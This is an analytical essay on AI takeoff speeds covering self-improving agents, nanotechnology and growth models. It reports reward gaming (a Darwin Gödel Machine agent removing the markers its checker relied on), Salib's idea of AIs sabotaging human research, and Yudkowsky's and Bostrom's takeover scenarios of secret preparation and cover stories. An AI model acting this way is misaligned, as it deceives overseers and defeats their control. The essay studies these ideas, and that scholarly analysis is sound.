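Hanson accepted that machines might bring much faster growth, as farming and industry had, but he doubted that a small project could capture most of that growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, describes the process he envisioned, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and each technology becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

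Hanson's argument began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a venture capitalist should be sceptical of this plan. Hanson then asked why a small team of AIs improving themselves should be more believable. Bursts of mutual improvement are common, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly, and only three in history have had a large and lasting effect on world growth.

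Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ideas, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. In his view, a few more brilliant ideas would not have saved Engelbart's group, and even a visit to the future to see modern software would not have helped it much.

Hanson took a similar view of minds. Lenat believed that EURISKO had stalled because it knew too little, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky thought this a waste, because facts without the right algorithms are only stored text. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. If Lenat was right, an AI can't become generally capable by rearranging its own code, because it needs an enormous amount of knowledge, most of which exists elsewhere. Yudkowsky's view implied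 that a small group with the right algorithm could acquire that knowledge with few resources.

Suppose a hundred equal projects each find one improvement a month, each improvement raises performance by 1%, and all the improvements can be combined. If everyone shares, every project becomes about 2.7 times as good each month. If one project keeps its own discoveries secret but copies everyone else's, its lead grows by only 1% a month. A project that neither shares nor copies improves by 1% a month, while the others improve by almost 170%. To win alone, it would need to find improvements about as fast as all the others put together.

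Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. The gap widens if success depends on a few crucial choices, if winning once makes it easier to win again, and if the first to seize a resource can keep it. It narrows if information leaks, if common standards let competitors use what leaks, or if competitors buy parts from one another or own shares in one another. He believed leaks were the main reason farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than earlier transitions had. The first life on Earth, for example, seems to have eliminated every rival.

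Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure what the word meant, and saw no reason why AIs should build up a greater advantage than teams of people with tools. They also argued about whether nanotechnology could let one project stop depending on everyone else's factories.

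With recursivity, the secretive project in the example above doesn't stay at one improvement a month. If each discovery lets it find the next one sooner, it may eventually overtake the other ninety-nine. But the others also have AI, and they can feed their pooled improvements back into it. A single winner therefore needs more than fast feedback, such as lasting secrecy, a threshold it crosses well before anyone else, or improvements that work only in its own system. Hanson's argument is mainly about who takes off. If improvements spread quickly, the whole industry could still go through a hard takeoff together.

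### Hall's charge of circularity

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall agreed that AI would improve itself but disputed how quickly. In *Engineering Utopia* (2008), he argued that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular because they seem to assume superhuman abilities from the start. In these stories, a young AI redesigns its own mind, invents better hardware and sets up its own industry. Each of these tasks now occupies a large share of the world's experts, so a system that could do all of them in a night would already be the superintelligence whose origin the story is meant to explain.

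Hall thought that a newly built AI would do better to specialise in whatever it did best and buy the rest. The whole world constantly improves the products on the market, and one system would struggle to keep up with all of them. This adds to Hanson's case by giving even an AI that wants to grow as fast as possible a self-interested reason to trade.

The charge of circularity is strong against a seed AI that begins with modest abilities. Yudkowsky answered that programmers would push the system up to the threshold, but then the hard part of the work happens at the speed of human research. The charge is weaker against a system that matches a good researcher and runs in thousands of fast copies, because together the copies could do far more research than any human team without any of them being superhuman. The argument is then no longer circular, though it still needs evidence that the extra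 research would produce large enough gains.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the different kinds of self-improving software and the limits that computation puts on them. The most thorough design on paper is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. One part of the program deals with the world while another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches, as soon as it proves that

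expected utility of switching now > expected utility of searching further

The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine doesn't settle for a small gain that would block a larger one. People choose the utility function and the starting assumptions, but the machine can change these too if it proves that the change is an improvement by its current standards.

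This shows that thorough self-rewriting is coherent, but we can infer very little about takeoff from it. The machine must wait for a proof, and nothing limits how long the search takes. Some useful changes may be unprovable because formal systems of this kind are incomplete, as Kurt Gödel showed. For most changes to a complex program, nobody knows how to prove that they will help in the real world.

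Neural networks have made the original picture of a seed AI harder to apply. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reads its own source code, finds a poor algorithm and replaces it. A modern language model has rather little such code. A fairly short program trains it, and most of its ability lies in billions of numerical weights that training adjusts. Nobody wrote these weights or can read them as one reads a program. One reader of the 2008 debate had raised the possibility that an AI's code would be small and already well optimised, while its mind would lie in a mass of connections too complex for it to understand.

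Such a system can still contribute to its own improvement. It can write better training code, design a better network, produce training data for its successor, and improve the tools and instructions through which people use the existing model. Changes to the tools take minutes, but a new network usually needs another training run, which takes a lot of time and money for the largest models. The quick changes therefore affect the less important part of the system, and changing the network itself takes much longer than Yudkowsky suggested. Better methods for reading and editing weights might narrow this gap.

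Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the short loop in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), using trials instead of proof. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and a language model studies that agent's failures and suggests a change. The agent then edits its own code to make the change. If the new version still works, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

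After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them. When the researchers let only the original agent do the editing, the final result was worse. This difference is direct, if small, evidence of recursion, because agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents.

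The language model never changed, however, and neither did the tests or the rule for choosing the next agent from the archive. The gains came from giving a fixed model better tools, which can presumably improve its performance only so far. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. A self-improving system also needs a measure of improvement, and it can find ways to raise that measure without improving. In a side experiment, the researchers asked for agents that would not falsely claim to have used a tool, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on.

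AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also works on the longer loop. People give it a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, known since 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

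One of AlphaEvolve's results fed back into Gemini. It sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. That piece must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%, so large gains have to come from many parts of the process. The developers described the gains as moderate and said one round of this feedback took months. People still chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and decided which results to use.

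EURISKO's heuristics stopped producing good ideas. A language model produces far better ones, and both 2025 systems found improvements that people then measured. Neither result comes close to showing that each round of improvement makes the next one larger.

### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

People set up the improvement loop in each of these systems and told it what to do, whereas the classic argument expects an advanced AI to start the process by itself. Stephen Omohundro set out the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with better abilities, and a change to an AI's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so the benefits of an improvement can far outweigh the resources it takes, even when it takes a lot. Omohundro therefore expected an AI with almost any goal to look for such improvements and to try to get around obstacles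 that people put in its way.

Omohundro also argued that an AI would protect its goals from change, since a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Protecting its goals can conflict with improving itself. If an AI can't be sure that a more capable version will share its goals, creating that version may be the worst thing it can do by its own standards.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib bases his argument on this conflict. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" metaphorically, for systems that act as if they had such states. He accepts the usual reasons why a powerful AI might endanger people: high ability is compatible with any goal, most goals give a reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, and it is hard to give an AI the intended goals. He then points out that the same reasons apply to an AI that builds a more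 capable AI.

Salib gives two reasons why an AI may fail to pass on its goal by copying it into its successor. First, a goal can refer to its owner. If an AI's goal is to maximise the paper clips that it makes itself, an exact copy would aim to maximise its own output and become a competitor. Second, the goal that the AI learned may differ from the one that people wrote down. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them always helped. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys first. If it trained a successor with the original reward, the successor might learn yet another goal. The AI may also be no more able than we are to read its learned goal from its weights.

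Whether an AI holds back then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the right goals, which Salib calls alignment. He considers all six possible orders and thinks this one is the most likely. Most people can understand the danger, far fewer can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that reached human level would therefore stop there until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts a plateau instead of the classic argument's takeoff, at least "if the AIs have any say".

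Salib's argument depends heavily on that condition. He excludes systems that people use as tools to improve AI, because such systems have no goals of their own to protect. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are tools of this kind, and a company could use them to run an intelligence explosion regardless of what a more independent AI might prefer. Salib also recognises that people could push AI past the human level themselves, but he replies that the AIs might cooperate to stop this, for example by corrupting data or adding errors to code. An AI that avoided self-improvement to protect its own goals, and might sabotage human research for the same reason, would hardly be safe.

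Some improvements also avoid the problem. If an AI makes its existing network run twice as fast on the same chips, the weights don't change, so there is no successor with new goals. Salib discusses faster hardware and argues that an AI would have to build it in the physical world, where people might notice, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. The point about building hardware doesn't apply to more efficient software. A change in speed might still change the AI's priorities, but that seems a weaker reason to hold back than the risk of training a new mind.

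Finally, the AI has to compare a successor of its own with whatever would exist otherwise. Caution would make sense if it could stay as it is indefinitely, but companies regularly replace their models. An AI that expects to be replaced next year may do better to help build its replacement, even if it can pass on its goals only imperfectly, than to have no influence on the replacement's goals. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that can also stop everyone else from building a successor.

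## Molecular nanotechnology in the takeoff argument, from 1986

The early equations left out the time needed to manufacture new chips. Molecular nanotechnology entered the takeoff argument mainly as a way around this delay. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). A later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), gives three reasons to think the technology is feasible: living things already contain molecular machines, chemists can already make complex molecules, and the proposal agrees with the principles of physics.

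### A machine that copies itself

Drexler's basic device is the assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell. It has an arm about a hundred atoms long, which adds atoms or small groups of atoms to a structure by following instructions on a molecular tape. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint Drexler's estimate for an assembler that can copy itself. Its arms, tape reader, chemical processors and simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. Drexler assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin. He also assumed that the machine places a million atoms per second, which is roughly as fast as the quickest enzymes process molecules. One copy then takes

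1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes, close to the time a bacterium needs under good conditions.

One such machine working alone would build 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also builds copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in the same ten hours. Drexler estimated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. By the same arithmetic, they would outweigh the Earth after about 38 hours, so a shortage of materials or energy would have to stop the doubling long before then.

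Growth could be fast enough for a hard takeoff even if replicators copied themselves much more slowly than Drexler estimated. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall (1999) estimated that his simple replicator would take about 28 hours to copy itself. He wanted enough of them to carry out 10²⁰ assembly steps per second, which is about seven grams of product an hour if each step adds one carbon atom. This would take 60 doublings, or 69 days, compared with 17 hours at Drexler's speed. Both times are short enough for a hard takeoff, despite the hundredfold difference. If copying took a month, the same growth would take five years, which is too slow.

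Drexler later dropped the free-floating replicators. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, he described a desktop factory whose machines stay in fixed positions. Very small machines join molecules into blocks, and successively larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler as saying that if every stage combines a thousand pieces, it takes only ten stages to get from molecules to a car. The factory would produce about a kilogram an hour. It could also make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially without free-floating replicators.

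### Why takeoff stories include it

Nanotechnology does two jobs in these stories. It removes the wait for factories, and it supplies better computers on which the AI can think.

If each generation of chips takes some minimum time, Solomonoff's singularity becomes ordinary exponential growth. A factory that could build a new kind of computer in hours would greatly reduce that minimum. The new computers would speed up research on the next design, making the factory part of the feedback loop. In some versions of the argument, the AI turns bedrock into a giant computer and uses it to redesign its own mind.

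The best-known scenario is in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. The outside world would seem almost motionless to it, so Yudkowsky expected it to look for a fast way of acting on matter. In his outline, the AI designs some simple molecular machines, gets people to make them without knowing what they are for, and uses them to build better ones. He thought this might conceivably take about a week. He presented this as only one possible path, and expected an AI that found it blocked to look for another.

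Bostrom described a similar scenario in *Superintelligence*, in which the AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly once it no longer needs human cooperation. Nanotechnology is his example of how it might gain physical power, though he thought a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any people could invent.

Both scenarios start with an AI that is already far more capable than people and describe how it could gain physical power. They give no independent reason to expect the earlier rise in intelligence, so they are open to Hall's charge of circularity if used to explain how an AI becomes superintelligent.

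### The 2008 argument over manufacturing

During his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked in *Total Nano Domination* (2008) whether nanotechnology would spread gradually across many countries, as computing had, or give one group a sudden lead. He thought it more dangerous than computing because a nanofactory could replace most of its own suppliers. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but it still had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose progress it did not control. A nanofactory could use the atoms around it as perfect spare parts, and if it could make solar cells, it could also supply its own energy.

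Yudkowsky did not think the first group to build a replicator would automatically win. If one of a hundred competing groups succeeded a week early, its replicators might have time to spread across the Earth, which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated some could do in two days. But the group would still need designs for something useful to build. Self-replication also comes in degrees. A machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. Such machines could multiply only as fast as the chips were supplied, so competitors with slightly worse machines could stay close to the leader.

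Yudkowsky also thought the assumptions in *Nanosystems* were properly cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects. He compared the problem to software, where programmers control every bit in a computer but still need an enormous amount of work to make the bits do something useful. Cheap manufacturing would not eliminate this work.

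The danger would grow if the researchers also ran on the computers that the factory made. Yudkowsky imagined several countries racing to produce "uploads" (digital copies of human minds) in a world that already had nanotechnology. At ten thousand times human speed, a 50-minute lead would give the leading team almost a year of research, which it could use to make its uploads faster still. Hanson asked whether the scenario depended on a team doubling its production in much less than a day. Yudkowsky replied that the volume of production was not the main point, because a fairly small amount of very good hardware would be enough. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity could run more uploads than there were human researchers.

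Hanson answered with selections from his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, and his book with Yudkowsky reprints them. He argued that futurists picture self-sufficient units, such as space colonies and desktop factories, because they underestimate how much everyone gains from trade. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build one there. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. Drexler's factory would also have to automate its quality control, waste handling and error recovery, which Hanson thought would take far more advanced AI than existed then.

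This last point is a good reason not to expect nanofactories before advanced AI, but it applies less to takeoff scenarios, in which the advanced AI comes first.

In *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson suspected that people wrongly expected all production to become local, as computing had when personal computers replaced shared ones. For processing bulk materials, output rises with the volume of the equipment, while cost rises roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much, halving the unit cost. Smaller plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the best size depends on the product. Hanson added that an AI would find it harder to hide its preparations if it depended on distant factories.

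Yudkowsky replied that a socially skilled AI could invent cover stories for its purchases. Hanson objected that this presupposed too much intelligence, since a week-old machine that had bought only a few small things would have to know how to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. His economic argument doesn't rule out an AI building its own industry, because it might accept high costs in return for independence. But the argument does imply that self-sufficiency would normally slow the AI down, unless its technology was already much better than everybody else's.

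### The dispute over feasibility

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers. Freitas and Merkle note that these are objections to mechanosynthesis, the building of molecules by mechanically positioning their parts. The objections don't show that a machine cannot copy itself.

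Two years later *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules in position, and bonds between neighbouring atoms would keep the atoms in each molecule in place. Enzymes also guide reactions without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins.

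Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that they need water and that nobody can use them to make a crystal of silicon, steel or most of the other materials in modern technology. He said a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in the right place and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes.

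Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably this way to be very short. In a 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had yet to find a scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water.

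Drexler has the stronger argument about water, since plenty of precise chemistry happens without it. Smalley's point about the list of reactions is harder to answer, because only experiments can show which ones work. But a short list might be enough, since living cells build a huge variety of machines by joining about twenty kinds of amino acid with the same type of bond.

The most careful official assessment is the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US nanotechnology programme. Its committee first considered self-assembly, in which molecules drift together and form a structure by themselves. This works for materials and simple devices, but the chance of an error rises with the number of parts. If a machine has a billion parts and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being misplaced, only about 37% of copies will be perfect. If the chance is one in a million,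 the average copy will contain a thousand faults. Factories and cells deal with this by checking and replacing parts, and a complex molecular machine would have to do the same.

The committee also looked at building with atomic precision. In 2004 researchers had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, and the committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns at that scale. But such experiments were slow and difficult, and a practical factory would need very few errors, high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded, in a passage quoted in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), that people could calculate what such systems might achieve but could not predict it with confidence. According to a summary in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*,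 the committee wanted experiments to test the predictions.

Progress has fallen short of Drexler's prediction, recalled in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), of assemblers within 30 years of 1986. Later critics have concentrated on "diamondoid" machines, whose atoms would form strong, rigid structures like those in diamond. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes the original hope that one working nanofactory would quickly lead to a vast number of others. Researchers have modelled many of the necessary reactions on computers, but nobody has built a working diamondoid factory or anything close to one. This is evidence that the problem is hard for people, but weaker evidence about what a much better researcher could do, particularly since no government ever paid for the large, coordinated engineering effort that Drexler thought necessary.

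### Living cells as proof

Supporters can point to an existing self-replicating molecular machine, the living cell. A bacterium contains the instructions for its own parts and the machinery to make them, and it can copy itself in well under an hour. Ribosomes given the right instructions can also make proteins that no organism has ever contained. The laws of physics therefore allow at least some molecular replicators.

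Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, replies in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that no bacterium is really self-sufficient, because it depends on other organisms for food. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. Szabo suspects a general trade-off between replicating quickly and being able to live on anything. He adds that success with proteins doesn't guarantee success with diamond, which offers a much narrower choice of parts. There may be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself in practice.

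Yudkowsky, who relies on the example of cells elsewhere, also warned that they make self-replication look easier than it is. Every organism can reproduce because natural selection eliminates those that can't, whereas an engineer has to design that ability deliberately.

The example is strongest if it doesn't depend on machines made of diamond. An AI could in principle use modified cells or machines made of protein, which would be softer and more limited than Drexler's but are known to be possible. They would also need what living things need, including suitable temperatures, nutrients and usually water. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes, but needs like these have helped keep them from covering the planet.

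### Experiments take time

A further objection applies even if every machine Drexler described is possible. Thinking faster doesn't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. One reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked whether researchers running at high speed would get results earlier from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

Suppose human scientists would need 30 years to develop an assembler and would spend a third of that time waiting for experiments and equipment. An AI that thought infinitely fast but ran the same experiments would still need ten years. To finish in a month, it would have to cut the waiting by a factor of 120.

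It could save time by running many experiments at once, although that doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last. A hundred such experiments that take a day each will take a hundred days, however many laboratories are available. It might also replace some experiments with simulations, or learn more from existing data. It could choose designs with wide safety margins, so that it didn't need to know every detail of how they behave. These are plausible reasons to expect large savings, but they don't show that the work would take only a week, or even a year. Simulations have to be accurate enough to trust, and they can miss faults the designer didn't anticipate.

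The delay would also shrink as the project advanced. Very small machines move very fast, so an AI with working assemblers could build and test new ones quickly. Until it had assemblers, it would depend on ordinary laboratories and the people who ran them. This early period is probably the main obstacle to the week-long scenario.

### What AI protein design has changed

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario began with solving the protein folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its parts. Many readers found this hard to believe. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Other systems now design new proteins with a chosen shape, and neither task required a superintelligence. Drexler had argued in 1981 that design should be easier than prediction, because a designer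 can choose proteins that fold predictably.

AlphaFold also provides evidence for both sides of the dispute over experiments. It often saves months of laboratory work on a new protein, but it learned to do so from well over 100,000 structures that people had measured over about fifty years. An AI may therefore be able to skip experiments in fields with such a record. No similar record exists for machines that build with diamond.

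A protein with the right shape may still not do the right job, so researchers make and test their designs, often many for each success. A programmable factory would need many parts that work together, correct their errors and copy the whole system. Nobody has designed one from new proteins. The progress has made the first step of the old scenario much more believable, but most of the later steps are still unresolved.

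Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put less weight on any particular technology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They still use living things to show how much molecular machinery can do, but they compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a very strong chess program. A person can't predict the program's moves but can be confident that it will win. This comparison helps explain why the argument could still hold if one scenario turned out to be impossible. It is less useful for predicting speed, because chess leaves out the time needed to build things. In the book's fictional scenario, the AI still depends for some time on people to keep its infrastructure running.

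### Whether a hard takeoff needs it

A hard takeoff in capability doesn't need nanotechnology. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also expected an AI to gain from better software, new ideas and more of the computers that already exist. He argued that an AI might quickly rent or take over ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, that would be a considerable speed-up, and each later improvement would run on all the additional machines. He also thought existing processors could support much more intelligent thought than anyone yet knew how to get from them. These claims may be wrong, but they don't depend on whether nanotechnology works.

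Some people sympathetic to the wider argument would rather leave nanotechnology out. In the discussion *For FAI*, one participant said that the step from a smart computer to nanobots made the whole case seem less serious, and that people already accept that very intelligent machines could do great good or harm. Leaving nanotechnology out is sensible when it is only an illustration, but doing so can also hide a gap in the argument, because an AI that has become very capable on existing computers still needs some way to affect the physical world. It might use money, persuasion or ordinary robots, each of which has its own delays.

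Progress could also be very fast by historical standards without reaching Yudkowsky's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If a century of progress took three years and nanotechnology advanced at the average rate, thirty years of work on it would take about eleven months. A field that depended heavily on slow experiments would take longer.

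Nanotechnology matters most after an AI has used up the easy gains on existing hardware. Without it, further growth would have to wait for chip factories, power stations and robots. Some later growth models treat nanotechnology as a final stage that comes after these. An AI could therefore go through a hard takeoff in software and then spend years building up its physical power.

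## Returns on reinvested intelligence, 2010 to 2018

A takeoff in software still requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for the gains to build up, a step missing from Good's argument. Sandberg surveyed mathematical models of a technological singularity and found many equations for economic and technological growth but a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. He thought this might be the hardest problem in the field, because a modeller would need to bound how capable superhuman minds can be and how fast they can improve.

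Economists had often excluded explosive growth from the start. Sandberg's example is a paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen on the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, where A is knowledge. They ruled out p above 1 because knowledge would become infinite at some future date, and p below 1 because knowledge would have started from nothing at some past date. That left only exponential growth, where p = 1. Sandberg objected that an equation doesn't have to hold for all time to be useful. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, which mark the point where the theory stops applying. The exponent, and so the size of the returns on intelligence, is therefore an empirical question.

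### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed Good's argument as three premises: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers, a philosopher, bases the step from human-level AI to more intelligent AI on what he calls an extendible method, one that produces more intelligent systems when people improve it. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce a genius by improving the method. Copying a brain into a computer isn't extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because people can nearly always improve the programs and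 learning algorithms.

The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead keep halving, as in the counterexample to Good's argument, the rise soon levels off. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found the thesis plausible. His main evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important, even though the difference in their ability is fairly small.

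This is weak support. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not mean greater design ability.

Chalmers had anticipated the second problem. He showed that the argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, provided that other important abilities rise with it. This avoids the need for a single measure of intelligence, but it raises the question of which abilities would rise together, since programming ability might explode without much improvement in an ability like diplomacy.

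Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't imply a hard takeoff. At two years per generation, those 49 generations would take 98 years. In Chalmers's faster scenario, where each machine is also twice as fast as its designer, they would take less than four years, but most of that speed comes from the hardware. For this reason, he separated the "intelligence explosion" from the "speed explosion" and required only that each step happen within decades.

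### Hardware overhang

A fast takeoff might come from computers that already exist when someone writes the right program. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a common forecast that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power within decades and that human-level AI would follow. Critics replied that having powerful computers doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg argued that if the critics are right, AI will come later but the takeoff will be sharper.

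Suppose a project can afford just enough hardware to run one human-level AI, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. If the program takes another twenty years to write, the same money will then run about a thousand AIs. This surplus computing power is called a hardware overhang. Sandberg's talk summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that an early takeoff would at first go only as fast as hardware improves, while a late one could be very abrupt. He found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

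The owners could use the surplus to run more copies or to run each copy faster. Salamon (2011) listed both among four reasons to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AI. The choice matters because of how Shulman and Sandberg explained slow progress in software. They thought that important ideas depend on one another and that 10,000 people working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. Ten thousand copies at human speed would have the same problem. Faster copies would avoid it while thinking but not while waiting for an experiment. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar concern about today's AI agents, since a sudden increase in their number helps only if someone can coordinate them.

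The overhang also depends on developers leaving useful hardware idle for years. One comment in *Superintelligence 6* calls this surprising, because more computing power can partly make up for worse software. Companies developing large language models bought enormous amounts of hardware, so much of the overhang Shulman and Sandberg described may never build up.

Research labour could still make a large one-time jump, because companies already need many chips to serve their users. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay sceptical of a takeoff, roughly estimates from the use of ChatGPT that the first company with human-level AI could run about 140,000 copies, equivalent to perhaps a million human researchers. The essay assumes that about 10,000 people would have contributed to the system, so research labour would rise a hundredfold. Further growth would need better software or more chips.

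### Yudkowsky and the return on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took up Sandberg's complaint about the lack of models. He asked what an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He returned to Fermi's reactor, this time distinguishing two kinds of neutron. Most neutrons appear immediately when an atom splits, but about 0.6% appear after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the multiplication factor k would have been below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they appeared. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

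An AI gets an immediate return when it improves its code or rents more computers, but a delayed return when it has to wait for a new chip factory. The speed of a takeoff may therefore depend on whether the quick returns alone can sustain the process. Yudkowsky said he meant the reactor only as a simple starting case, and that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down.

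He described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if the return on work equals its base-10 logarithm, a thousand units of work return 3. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the return only to 3.0013, and reinvesting 3.0013 units instead of 3 changes almost nothing. In a "combustion", AI gradually takes over research and raises the growth rate of the whole economy, which might eventually double in size every few months. In an "explosion", quick returns let one AI pull far ahead before it needs new factories.

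Chess seems to support the fizzle, because when a fixed program's computing power grows exponentially, its search depth and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rise only linearly. Yudkowsky pointed out that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, so a fixed program understates what reinvestment could do. Elo is also a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither Elo nor the odds measure how much better the program would be at designing its successor.

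Yudkowsky supported the idea of an intelligence explosion by repeating his argument that natural selection had not met steeply diminishing returns on the way to the human brain. He added that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admitted this comparison was heavily oversimplified.

A similar argument starts from Moore's law. If unchanging brains could double computing power every two years, brains that improved along with the computers should double it faster. But the number of researchers and the money they spent were also growing, so part of that progress came from extra effort.

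### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom gave the question a simple form in *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the intelligence of the system. O is "optimization power", the skilled effort that people or machines put into improving it. R is "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. The equation is true by definition, so any forecast has to come from assumptions about O and R.

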